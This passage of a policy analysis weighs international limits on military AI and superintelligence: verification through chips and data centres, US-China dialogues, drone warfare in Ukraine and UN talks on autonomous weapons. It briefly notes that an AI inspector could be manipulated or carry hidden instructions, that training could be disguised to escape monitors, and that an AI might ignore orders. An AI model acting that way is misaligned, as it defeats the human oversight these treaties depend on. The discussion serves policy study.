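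Large data centres are hard to hide, but their purpose is much less obvious. Companies build the largest ones to train products they intend to sell, and a model that writes software for customers can also help to design its successor. A foreign government could therefore know exactly where a project was and still not know whether it was aimed at superintelligence.

### Strong and weak candidates

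The table applies the three conditions to eight developments. The ratings are judgements about whether a limit could work if the main governments wanted one.

| Development | Does it threaten every side? | Can outsiders tell it from ordinary use? | Can a state prove compliance safely? | Candidate for a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authority over nuclear launch | Yes, because a mistaken launch could destroy both sides | Only from inside the command system | No, but most states would gain little by cheating | Strong, as a pledge |
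| Very large training runs | Partly, because they could lead to superintelligence but also produce useful models | By size, though not by purpose | Probably, if it keeps military computing elsewhere | Strong for now |
| Strategic missile defence | Yes, because it could weaken each side's nuclear deterrent | Yes for radars and interceptors, no for software | Yes, largely through satellite photographs | Strong for the hardware |
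| Fully automated AI research | Yes, through a decisive edge or a loss of control | With difficulty, because automation increases gradually | With difficulty, because inspectors might learn research secrets | Doubtful |
| Cyber weapons against nuclear command or infrastructure | Yes, because every state has systems to protect | No, because spying tools look much the same | No, because showing a weapon lets the target repair the flaw | Weak as a ban, doubtful as a promise not to attack |
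| AI tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | Yes, for nuclear powers that rely on hiding | No, because the same sensors have many uses | No, because a navy would reveal what it can detect | Weak |
| Autonomous drones | Unevenly, because many states expect to gain from them | Often not, because many resemble civilian drones | With difficulty, because armed forces use them so widely | Weak |
| Decision support for commanders | Mainly where it affects nuclear decisions | No, because it runs on ordinary computers | No, because it contains war plans | Weak |

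Two of the strong candidates, AI control of nuclear launch and missile defence, concern nuclear weapons more than AI research. A state could accept both limits and continue to develop superintelligence.

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be almost impossible to verify, since inspectors would have to examine the most secret software a state owns. The ban could still last. Under the simplified condition, a state keeps an unmonitored deal if cheating brings no expected gain, and most leaders gain nothing by secretly letting AI make the launch decision. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on whether every nuclear power would observe the ban. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, designed to help ensure retaliation after an attack on its leaders, is a precedent for automating launch decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might want a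 similar system, because it would have more reason to fear that an enemy could destroy its command before it could respond.

The ban would also cover only the last step. A president with a few minutes to approve an AI's recommendation would still formally be in control, but might know nothing about the attack except what the AI had reported. A broader rule could require people to check warnings against sensors that don't use AI. That rule would be harder to verify, and armed forces would probably worry that it would slow them down.

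AI that tracks submarines is a much greater danger to nuclear deterrence, but a limit on it would be very hard to enforce. Navies want to find ordinary attack submarines as well as those carrying nuclear missiles, and the software for both tasks is largely the same. States could instead limit where they place sensors or send their ships. For example, each navy could stay out of certain waters where the other keeps its missile submarines. This would be easier to check, but each side would know where to look for the other's submarines if the agreement broke down.

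Missile defence is easier to limit because rivals can count interceptors and large radars, as Washington and Moscow did after 1972. They could not see whether AI software had become better at telling warheads from decoys, but a cap on interceptors would limit what better software could achieve. The main obstacle is that Washington does not currently want such a limit. In 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States, now known as Golden Dome.

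Inspections to verify a limit on cyber weapons would ruin the weapons a state was allowed to keep. A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed, so a state that showed the weapon to inspectors would soon have to replace it. A promise not to break into nuclear command systems is more realistic. Both sides have reason to want one, because a government that discovered an intruder in those systems during a crisis might think an attack had begun. The victim might discover a violation, but might not be able to prove who was responsible.

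Drones and decision-support systems are poor candidates for a general limit, and the United Nations' long-running talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty. Katzke and Futerman recommend separate agreements for such military systems, so that a dispute over drones would not prevent a deal on superintelligence.

### What monitors could learn from chips and data centres

Hardware is the most practical place to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the declared chips were still there, and verify the disposal of old ones. Satellite photographs would help them find undeclared sites.

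Chips could also help to verify their own location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a monitoring station's message within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the station. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that measurements from several stations could locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That would be enough to detect smuggling to another continent but not to identify the building that houses the chip.

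These measures are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. A limit on the United States and China would also require each country to declare its own chip production and let the other check it, because American export licences cannot account for chips that China makes for itself. Each country would also worry that the monitoring equipment could be used against it. A chip that reports its location could help an enemy choose targets, and one that a foreign government could switch off would be a serious weakness in a war.

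Once monitors know how many chips a site contains, they can estimate how large a training run it could support. Suppose a treaty bans runs of more than 10^27 calculations, and a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations per second. If the site used 40% of that capacity, it would need about 289 days to reach the limit. If each chip and its cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes use on average. Foreign governments could probably find such a site and would have months to react.

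Better algorithms could gradually make this limit useless by letting a state build the forbidden system without breaking the treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests. This is a good reason to monitor chips, but the computing power needed for a given level of ability may still fall. If new methods halved it every eight months, a state would need only one sixty-fourth as much after four years, and about 1,600 chips could produce the same model in 289 days. They would draw only about 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres.

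Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would soon have to inspect thousands of sites belonging to banks, universities and small companies. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across several sites, would make control harder. Mazarr expects developers to rely more on new training methods and networks of linked computers, which would also make control harder. A hardware limit is therefore most useful if governments adopt it early and treat it as a way to gain time.

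Monitors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while a single chip or a small group can answer a customer's question alone. A device attached to the cables could measure this traffic without reading it, much as the sensor at the missile factory identified banned missiles without revealing how the others worked. But developers now do much of their training by having models attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Most of that work looks like answering customers, so the traffic would be a less reliable sign of training.

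Fully automated research would be even harder to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working around the clock. The copies might run in the same data centre that serves a company's paying customers, and design a much better training method before anyone began a large training run. Inspectors could notice this only by seeing what the models were working on, which is what a laboratory most wants to hide from foreign competitors.

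Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could carry out the inspection. It would read a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether the laboratory was obeying the rules. Coe and Vaynman recommend a trusted third party to do the same job. Both governments would have to be sure that the AI had no hidden instructions and that the laboratory could not trick it. They have no good reason to be sure, since skilled attackers can still manipulate the most advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative.

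Katzke and Futerman would combine several imperfect methods, including satellites, informants, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of detecting a secret project, auditors 40% and informants 30%. If these chances are independent, the project has a 21% chance (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) of escaping all three, and a 79% chance of being discovered. In the earlier example, that would be enough to protect the ban on the weapon worth 50 but not the ban on the weapon worth 100. In practice the methods might fail together. A small project in an existing building, staffed by people the government trusted, could escape them all.

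Katzke and Futerman's argument for accepting imperfect verification holds only if each government prefers mutual restraint to winning. A government that believed it could win safely would see superintelligence as the most valuable weapon imaginable, so the chance of detection would have to be close to 100% to deter it from cheating.

### What governments and companies have promised

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only understanding between the American and Chinese leaders on a specific military use of AI, and it covers the easiest limit to agree on. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and sets no limit on how much AI may contribute to warnings or advice before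 a person decides.

The statement still has some value because officials in both countries can cite it against any future proposal to automate a launch. It also shows that the two governments can agree on a rule while they compete in most other areas. But neither gave up a weapon it wanted, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that required them to do so.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides planned another exchange by November. They have not announced a limit on any kind of AI, but the incident channel could help prevent some misunderstandings. For instance, if an American AI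 system accidentally broke into Chinese computers, Washington could explain the accident before Beijing treated it as an attack.

AI companies have also proposed going more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should pace development and promised to accept evaluators too, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

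Evaluators inside a company could do much of the monitoring a treaty would require. They could see how much of the company's research was being done by AI, and they might notice a dangerous project long before satellites could detect it. But American evaluators who report to American companies or officials would not reassure China. They would have to share at least a simple verdict with Beijing, and Chinese companies would have to accept comparable scrutiny.

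Anthropic and OpenAI would also be under pressure to abandon an agreement to slow down together if Meta or a Chinese company continued at full speed. The call for pacing therefore suggests that some developers fear the race, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop it. Because Amodei also wants democracies to keep a large lead, Chinese officials may see a proposal for joint restraint as an attempt to keep China in second place.

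### Whether armed forces would give up what they want

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the popular proposal of a voluntary moratorium that would begin when tests showed that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as hacking or operating on its own. They point out that militaries want those abilities. Such a test result might persuade a general to ask for more money. They also expect a treaty without verification or the threat of force to fail, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

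This is a strong argument against using hacking ability as the point at which everyone must stop. It is weaker against a limit on fully automated research, where a government might fear losing control of its own system. A general may want an AI that can break into enemy networks, but has no use for one that ignores orders. Hendrycks and colleagues say the means of verifying a moratorium do not exist, yet they recommend inspections and chip tracking in their own plan. If those measures can support deterrence, they could also support a treaty.

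The two sides disagree more deeply about enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues believe states will keep an agreement only if rivals can sabotage a violator's project. Katzke and Futerman think states that understood the danger would seldom need such threats, since none would want to start a race again. Their view depends on every important government continuing to see the danger the same way, despite elections, changes of leader and discoveries that might make AI seem easier to control.

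*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) gives a historical reason to doubt that states will agree on binding limits on AI. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes technologies that do physical damage directly from those that work through information. States have made treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but they have managed the internet's military uses mainly through non-binding advice from UN expert groups. They have made no agreement to restrict automation, which armed forces have used since the Second World War. She argues that leaders feel less urgency when the harm is hard to see and the technology has many uses, especially if controls might make their country give up an advantage.

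Dumbacher classes AGI as an information technology and thinks informal norms and regulation are more likely than arms control. Her examples fit the three conditions well, since software is hard to count and to separate from civilian use. But one of them, telecommunications, also shows that binding rules are possible. States have coordinated it since 1865 through what is now the International Telecommunication Union, whose radio regulations are a treaty. Interference harms everyone who uses the same frequencies, and anyone with a suitable receiver can detect it. A limit on AI would have a better chance if governments tied it to something similarly easy to observe, which is the main argument for monitoring chips and large data centres.

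Visible harm from AI may not lead states to limit it quickly. After Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years to agree to limit their nuclear missiles. Dumbacher's argument explains why leaders may be slow to act on AI, but a disaster might make them want the technology more.

Hostility between the United States and China does not rule out an agreement. An analysis of a broad range of past cases in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, found that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are better. In her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. If that applies to AI, the best opportunity for a limit might come from a change of government in Washington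 or Beijing, and might not last long.

In the meantime, the two governments could begin with dangers that neither military wants to create. Mazarr suggests that they coordinate against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons. Each could require its companies to block requests for help making such weapons, and they could warn each other of plots without opening military bases to inspection. This cooperation would not stop either country from seeking a decisive advantage, but it might make it easier for officials to discuss inspections of their largest data centres.

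## Why the race in drones and other battlefield AI goes on, and whether it stays separate

The limits that look most practical would not restrict most military AI. Armed forces already use such AI in war, and each war gives them new reasons to build more of it.

Russia and Ukraine both make millions of uncrewed vehicles a year, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Jake Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer. The study reports that Ukraine produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Most are *first-person-view* drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video. Russia also sends larger drones against Ukrainian cities and power stations. The Ukrainian air force counted 810 of these, including decoys, on one night in September 2025.

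### Why armies don't hold back

Jamming often breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian companies sell equipment that keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. One firm, The Fourth Law, supplies AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

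Suppose a drone costs $500 without such a module and $800 with it. If the module raises the success rate from 15% to 75%, the average cost of each drone that reaches its target falls from about $3,300 to about $1,070, and the average number of flights needed falls from nearly seven to 1.3. Saving flights may matter more than saving money, because skilled pilots are scarce. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. The gain is smaller than these figures suggest, since a drone that reaches its target may still miss the vulnerable part, and Steckler notes that the strikes remain imprecise.

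An army that gave up drones and other battlefield AI would lose soldiers within weeks. Giving up superintelligence, which nobody has built, would have no such immediate effect. The advantage from battlefield AI is also too small to drive a rival to desperate measures. Cheaper drone strikes, for example, do not threaten Russia's existence or cancel its nuclear deterrent. In Powell's account of preventive war, a state attacks when it expects a large and sudden loss of power. Drones that improve a little each month do not cause such a loss, so a rival copies the improvements instead of attacking.

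Copying is easy because most of the parts are cheap and sold commercially. Chinese companies hold over 80% of the world drone market, and both Russia and Ukraine build weapons with Chinese components. Both armies' drones have also contained Nvidia's Jetson processors, which run AI on small devices. Russia gets them on the grey market despite Western sanctions. Governments could not control this trade as they control enriched uranium without disrupting a large civilian industry.

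Designs spread as easily as parts. Iran developed the Shahed, a cheap long-range attack drone, and Russia has used it in huge numbers against Ukraine. SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps as few as 15 employees, then copied the Shahed. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and less than a year later the United States was flying the copy, called LUCAS, in combat against Iran. An agreement between the United States and China would not bind Iran, Russia, Ukraine, Israel or Turkey, all of which make armed drones.

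A limit on autonomous weapons would also be hard to inspect, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that picks its own targets without visibly changing the aircraft. Even after an attack, outsiders may not know who or what chose the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that public information does not always show how far people were involved.

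### What the United States and China are building

The Trump administration wants the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. American defence spending reached about $1 trillion in 2026, and the president has asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for 2027. The Pentagon's latest request includes $4.2 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure". A competition called Drone Dominance offers manufacturers more than $1 billion in contracts, and the army aims to obtain millions of drones within two or three years through a programme called SkyFoundry. Private investors put nearly $50 billion into defence technology in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier.

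China publishes much less. Its official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion). Outside estimates are higher, and the official budget does not show how much goes to AI. At a parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots, but a parade is poor evidence of how many it has or how well they work. China's lead in drone manufacturing is easier to verify, and in a long war it could matter more than any single model on display. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

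The 2026 war with Iran shows what AI can already do for a large air force. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. It used the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that helps staff find targets and plan attacks. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised that number to 5,000.

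American forces hit an average of about 340 targets a day in that period. If the official's figures are right, staff could process about 15 times as many targets as the forces were striking, so something else was limiting the campaign, perhaps aircraft, ammunition or the number of targets worth attacking. Steckler writes that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success. The United States is investigating an air strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 175 children and teachers. Whatever caused that strike, staff who process thousands of targets a day have less time to check each one.

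### Why wanting to race does not make a country fast

Steckler describes eight bottlenecks that slow the American armed forces' use of AI, using autonomous drones as his main example, and considers which bottlenecks would disappear in a war with China. He interviewed defence officials, engineers and people with experience of the war in Ukraine.

| Bottleneck | An American example | Likely effect of a major war |
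|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image-recognition models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would solve some problems but not all |
| Culture | For about a decade, the Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones that crews found unhelpful | Commanders would change their habits after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds | Officials would act much faster |
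| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk surveillance drone | Most resistance would fade |
| Industry | Manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | Shortages of parts would continue |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, needed about six years between its first flight and clearance for operations | Tests would be shorter, but commanders would still insist on basic reliability |
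| Integration | A warship captain fighting Houthi forces postponed an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Retraining and reorganising would remain difficult |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire | People would probably still approve attacks |

Replicator failed for several of these reasons. It had no budget of its own, so it had to use the services' existing contracts. A committee of officers chose most of the aircraft, and more than half of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. American manufacturers could not easily match that price, because the Pentagon restricts Chinese parts and American workers earn roughly ten times as much as comparable Ukrainian workers.

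Ukraine has shown how quickly an army can adapt when its country's survival is at stake. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there used to take one or two years, and now sometimes takes two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new drone does badly, "we simply stop using it". An air force could not treat an uncrewed fighter jet that way, because it would have only a few, each costing millions of dollars.

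The study is stronger on drones than on software. Maven spread faster than any American drone programme, and Steckler agrees that software is simpler to build and distribute. He also studied only one country's armed forces. China can manufacture more, but it has not fought a major war since 1979 and may have institutional problems of its own that peacetime exercises do not reveal.

Because of these delays, Washington can declare a race in battlefield AI and still fall behind. The delays also make a sudden advantage less likely, because a rival has years to notice new weapons as they move from the laboratory into service. But if one army had already retrained and reorganised and the other had not, a war could expose a gap that neither government knew about. Steckler warns that the loser might not have time to catch up.

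### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments say they want rules for *lethal autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. The resolution supported talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons.

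General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The convention can produce binding rules, but its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In early September 2026 they agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The text was easier to accept because American and Russian delegates had removed a demanding provision from the draft. The provision would have required a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's news report *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

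The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, though France also sought support for a mix of binding and voluntary rules.

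Russia resisted most openly. It objected to the presence of observers such as the European Union and demanded changes to passages that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. American diplomats sought a compromise but suggested negotiating for up to five years, while supporters of a treaty wanted to finish in one.

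The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate, under which government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

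China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or said they were willing to, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the *Guardian*. All three make armed drones, but their support is weak evidence that states can accept limits on weapons they are racing to build, because they risked little when they could expect Russia to object. China has also argued in the past for a narrow definition that covers weapons nobody can stop once they have started, which its own armed forces would have little use for.

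States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Others did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. After keeping the landmine treaty for years, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it because their fear of a Russian attack had grown. They put immediate defence ahead of a ban on weapons that are far easier to define and find than software.

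Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not slow drone production much. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. People still pilot nearly all drones in Ukraine, so both armies could keep making them by the million under such a treaty. The treaty would matter more in a few years if reliable software let one person send out hundreds of drones at a time.

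AI in nuclear command also divided the General Assembly. In December 2025, 118 states voted to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, with nine against and 44 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among those against. Washington, London and Paris had already promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have voted against the resolution because it also covered the systems that carry warnings and orders, and because it referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The American delegation said that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the week of the Geneva conference, but the discussion did not lead Washington to accept a treaty.

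### Where the two races overlap

Hendrycks and colleagues list "next-generation drones" among possible superweapons, alongside devices that disable electronics and cyberweapons that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure. They also advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons. These positions are consistent if drones can give a state subnuclear dominance at most, since rivals would keep their nuclear deterrents. Subnuclear dominance could still decide a war over Taiwan. A Chinese government that expected to lose such a war might see American drones as a reason to act, even if the drones never threatened its nuclear missiles.

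Eric Schmidt, one of the paper's three authors, has a commercial interest in drones. His companies make interceptors, attack drones and first-person-view drones that have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. This gives him direct knowledge of the war and a reason to favour a policy that restrains superintelligence but not drones.

The overlap is greatest in AI models. Claude helped American staff process targets in Iran, and AI laboratories use the same kinds of model to write software and speed up their own research. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over whether the armed forces could use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the restrictions Anthropic had demanded. Armed forces are now customers for the most advanced models, so a pause in developing those models would also hold back the tools officers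 use to plan attacks. Generals might therefore oppose limits on the research that leads to a superintelligence, even if they would never ask for one.

A Jetson processor is small enough to fly on a drone but would be very poor for training a large language model, so a treaty could restrict data-centre chips and leave drone processors alone. Data centres that run models for commanders would be harder to deal with, because developers could also use them for training or automated research. Katzke and Futerman's advice to keep the two kinds of computing apart would be expensive for armed forces, which want the newest models and enough computers to run them in a crisis.

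Battlefield cyber skills are harder to separate from strategic ones. An AI that finds flaws in an enemy's drone-control software could also look for flaws in a nuclear command network. The second task is much harder, but armies would improve the same basic skills by practising the first. A successful attack on a drone network would not show a rival how close the attacker was to breaching more important systems.

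### The raid on Russia's bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins, which lorry drivers carried close to the bases, apparently without knowing what was inside. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and the security service said AI could take over if a drone lost its signal.

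Some of the aircraft at the bases were Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. The attack also weakened part of Russia's nuclear force.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of the bombers that carry Russia's cruise missiles. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Analysts could confirm from satellite photographs that about a dozen were destroyed or seriously damaged. By Ukraine's figures, Russia had about 120 such bombers, so a dozen would be about a tenth of them. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 and cannot easily replace those it lost.

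The raid on Russia's bombers shows that cheap drones can reach nuclear forces, but it came nowhere near disarming Russia. The bombers stood in the open at known bases, and the attack took about a year and a half to plan. Russia still had nuclear missiles in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines. It responded with conventional missiles and drones.

A year earlier, in May 2024, Ukrainian drones had damaged a radar at Armavir that watches for incoming nuclear missiles. In a crisis, damage to such a radar could make a government think that a nuclear attack was coming, even though the damage destroys no warheads.

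### How small gains could add up

A state might approach a decisive edge without taking any single step that looked decisive. To destroy a lorry-mounted missile launcher, an attacker has to find it, get a weapon to it and disable it. Suppose a rival has 100 such launchers and the chance of success is the same at each of the three stages.

| Chance of success at each stage | Chance of destroying a launcher | Launchers left on average |
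|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 49 |
| 90% | 73% | 27 |
| 99% | 97% | 3 |

An army could justify every improvement as preparation for a conventional war. Better image recognition helps find tanks as well as launchers, navigation that withstands jamming also guides weapons to artillery, and a more accurate warhead also destroys tanks and artillery. The rival would see routine upgrades while the number of launchers it could expect to keep fell from 49 to three. Wildeford and Delaney's worry about "salami slicing" in AI research therefore applies to battlefield AI too, for which no one has even proposed a red line.

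The table assumes the defender does nothing, which is unrealistic. Suppose the attacker has reached 90% at each stage and the defender buys decoys that halve the attacker's chance of finding a real launcher. The chance of destroying a given launcher falls from 73% to 36%, and 64 launchers survive, more than survived at the start. The attacker would have to learn to recognise the decoys before making any further progress.

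Armies in Ukraine have often adapted in this way. When jamming became common, both sides began to control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which are immune to radio jamming. Troops hide from cameras with smoke and heat-masking cloaks, and set up inflatable or plywood decoy weapons. American marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A newer defence is the interceptor drone, which rams an attacking drone or explodes near it and costs far less than an air-defence missile.

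Such adaptation makes a conventional lead hard to keep, but one side can still get ahead for a time. Russia gained an early advantage with fibre-optic drones because senior Ukrainian commanders were slow to accept such a simple device. A nuclear power that was equally slow to protect its launchers would take a much greater risk.

Large numbers of small drones are also a poor way to disarm a nuclear power. Each carries a few kilograms of explosive, which could ruin a parked bomber or a radar but would do little to a concrete missile silo. Even a million of them could not reach a submerged submarine. The more serious danger is that the sensors and software developed for drones might guide larger weapons that can destroy those targets. A rival would then learn more from watching tests of long-range missiles and submarine-hunting equipment than from counting drones.

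### Fighting under the nuclear umbrella

Even if drones never threatened a nuclear deterrent, conventional and nuclear conflict would affect each other. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that two states may feel freer to fight a limited war if both are sure that neither will start a nuclear one, an idea now called the *stability-instability paradox*. If Snyder was right, measures that protect nuclear forces from AI could make conventional fighting more likely and increase the demand for battlefield AI.

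India and Pakistan are the usual example. They fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In May 2025 they fought again for four days with aircraft, missiles and large numbers of drones. Drones may add to the problem by making a first attack seem less risky, since no pilot can be killed or captured.

However, both of those conflicts ended before either army invaded much of the other's territory, and fear of nuclear war is one likely reason. NATO countries have armed Ukraine but have not sent their own troops to fight Russia. Nuclear weapons seem to restrain large conventional wars as well as nuclear ones, so the paradox is probably strongest for raids, border clashes and drone attacks.

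A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would test whether such fighting could stay limited. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and with a conventional one it threatens American bases and aircraft carriers. American commanders would want to use drones and AI to find the launchers quickly and protect their ships. To Chinese leaders, the same search could look like the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear missiles, and they might have to decide whether it was one before they knew how many launchers they had left.
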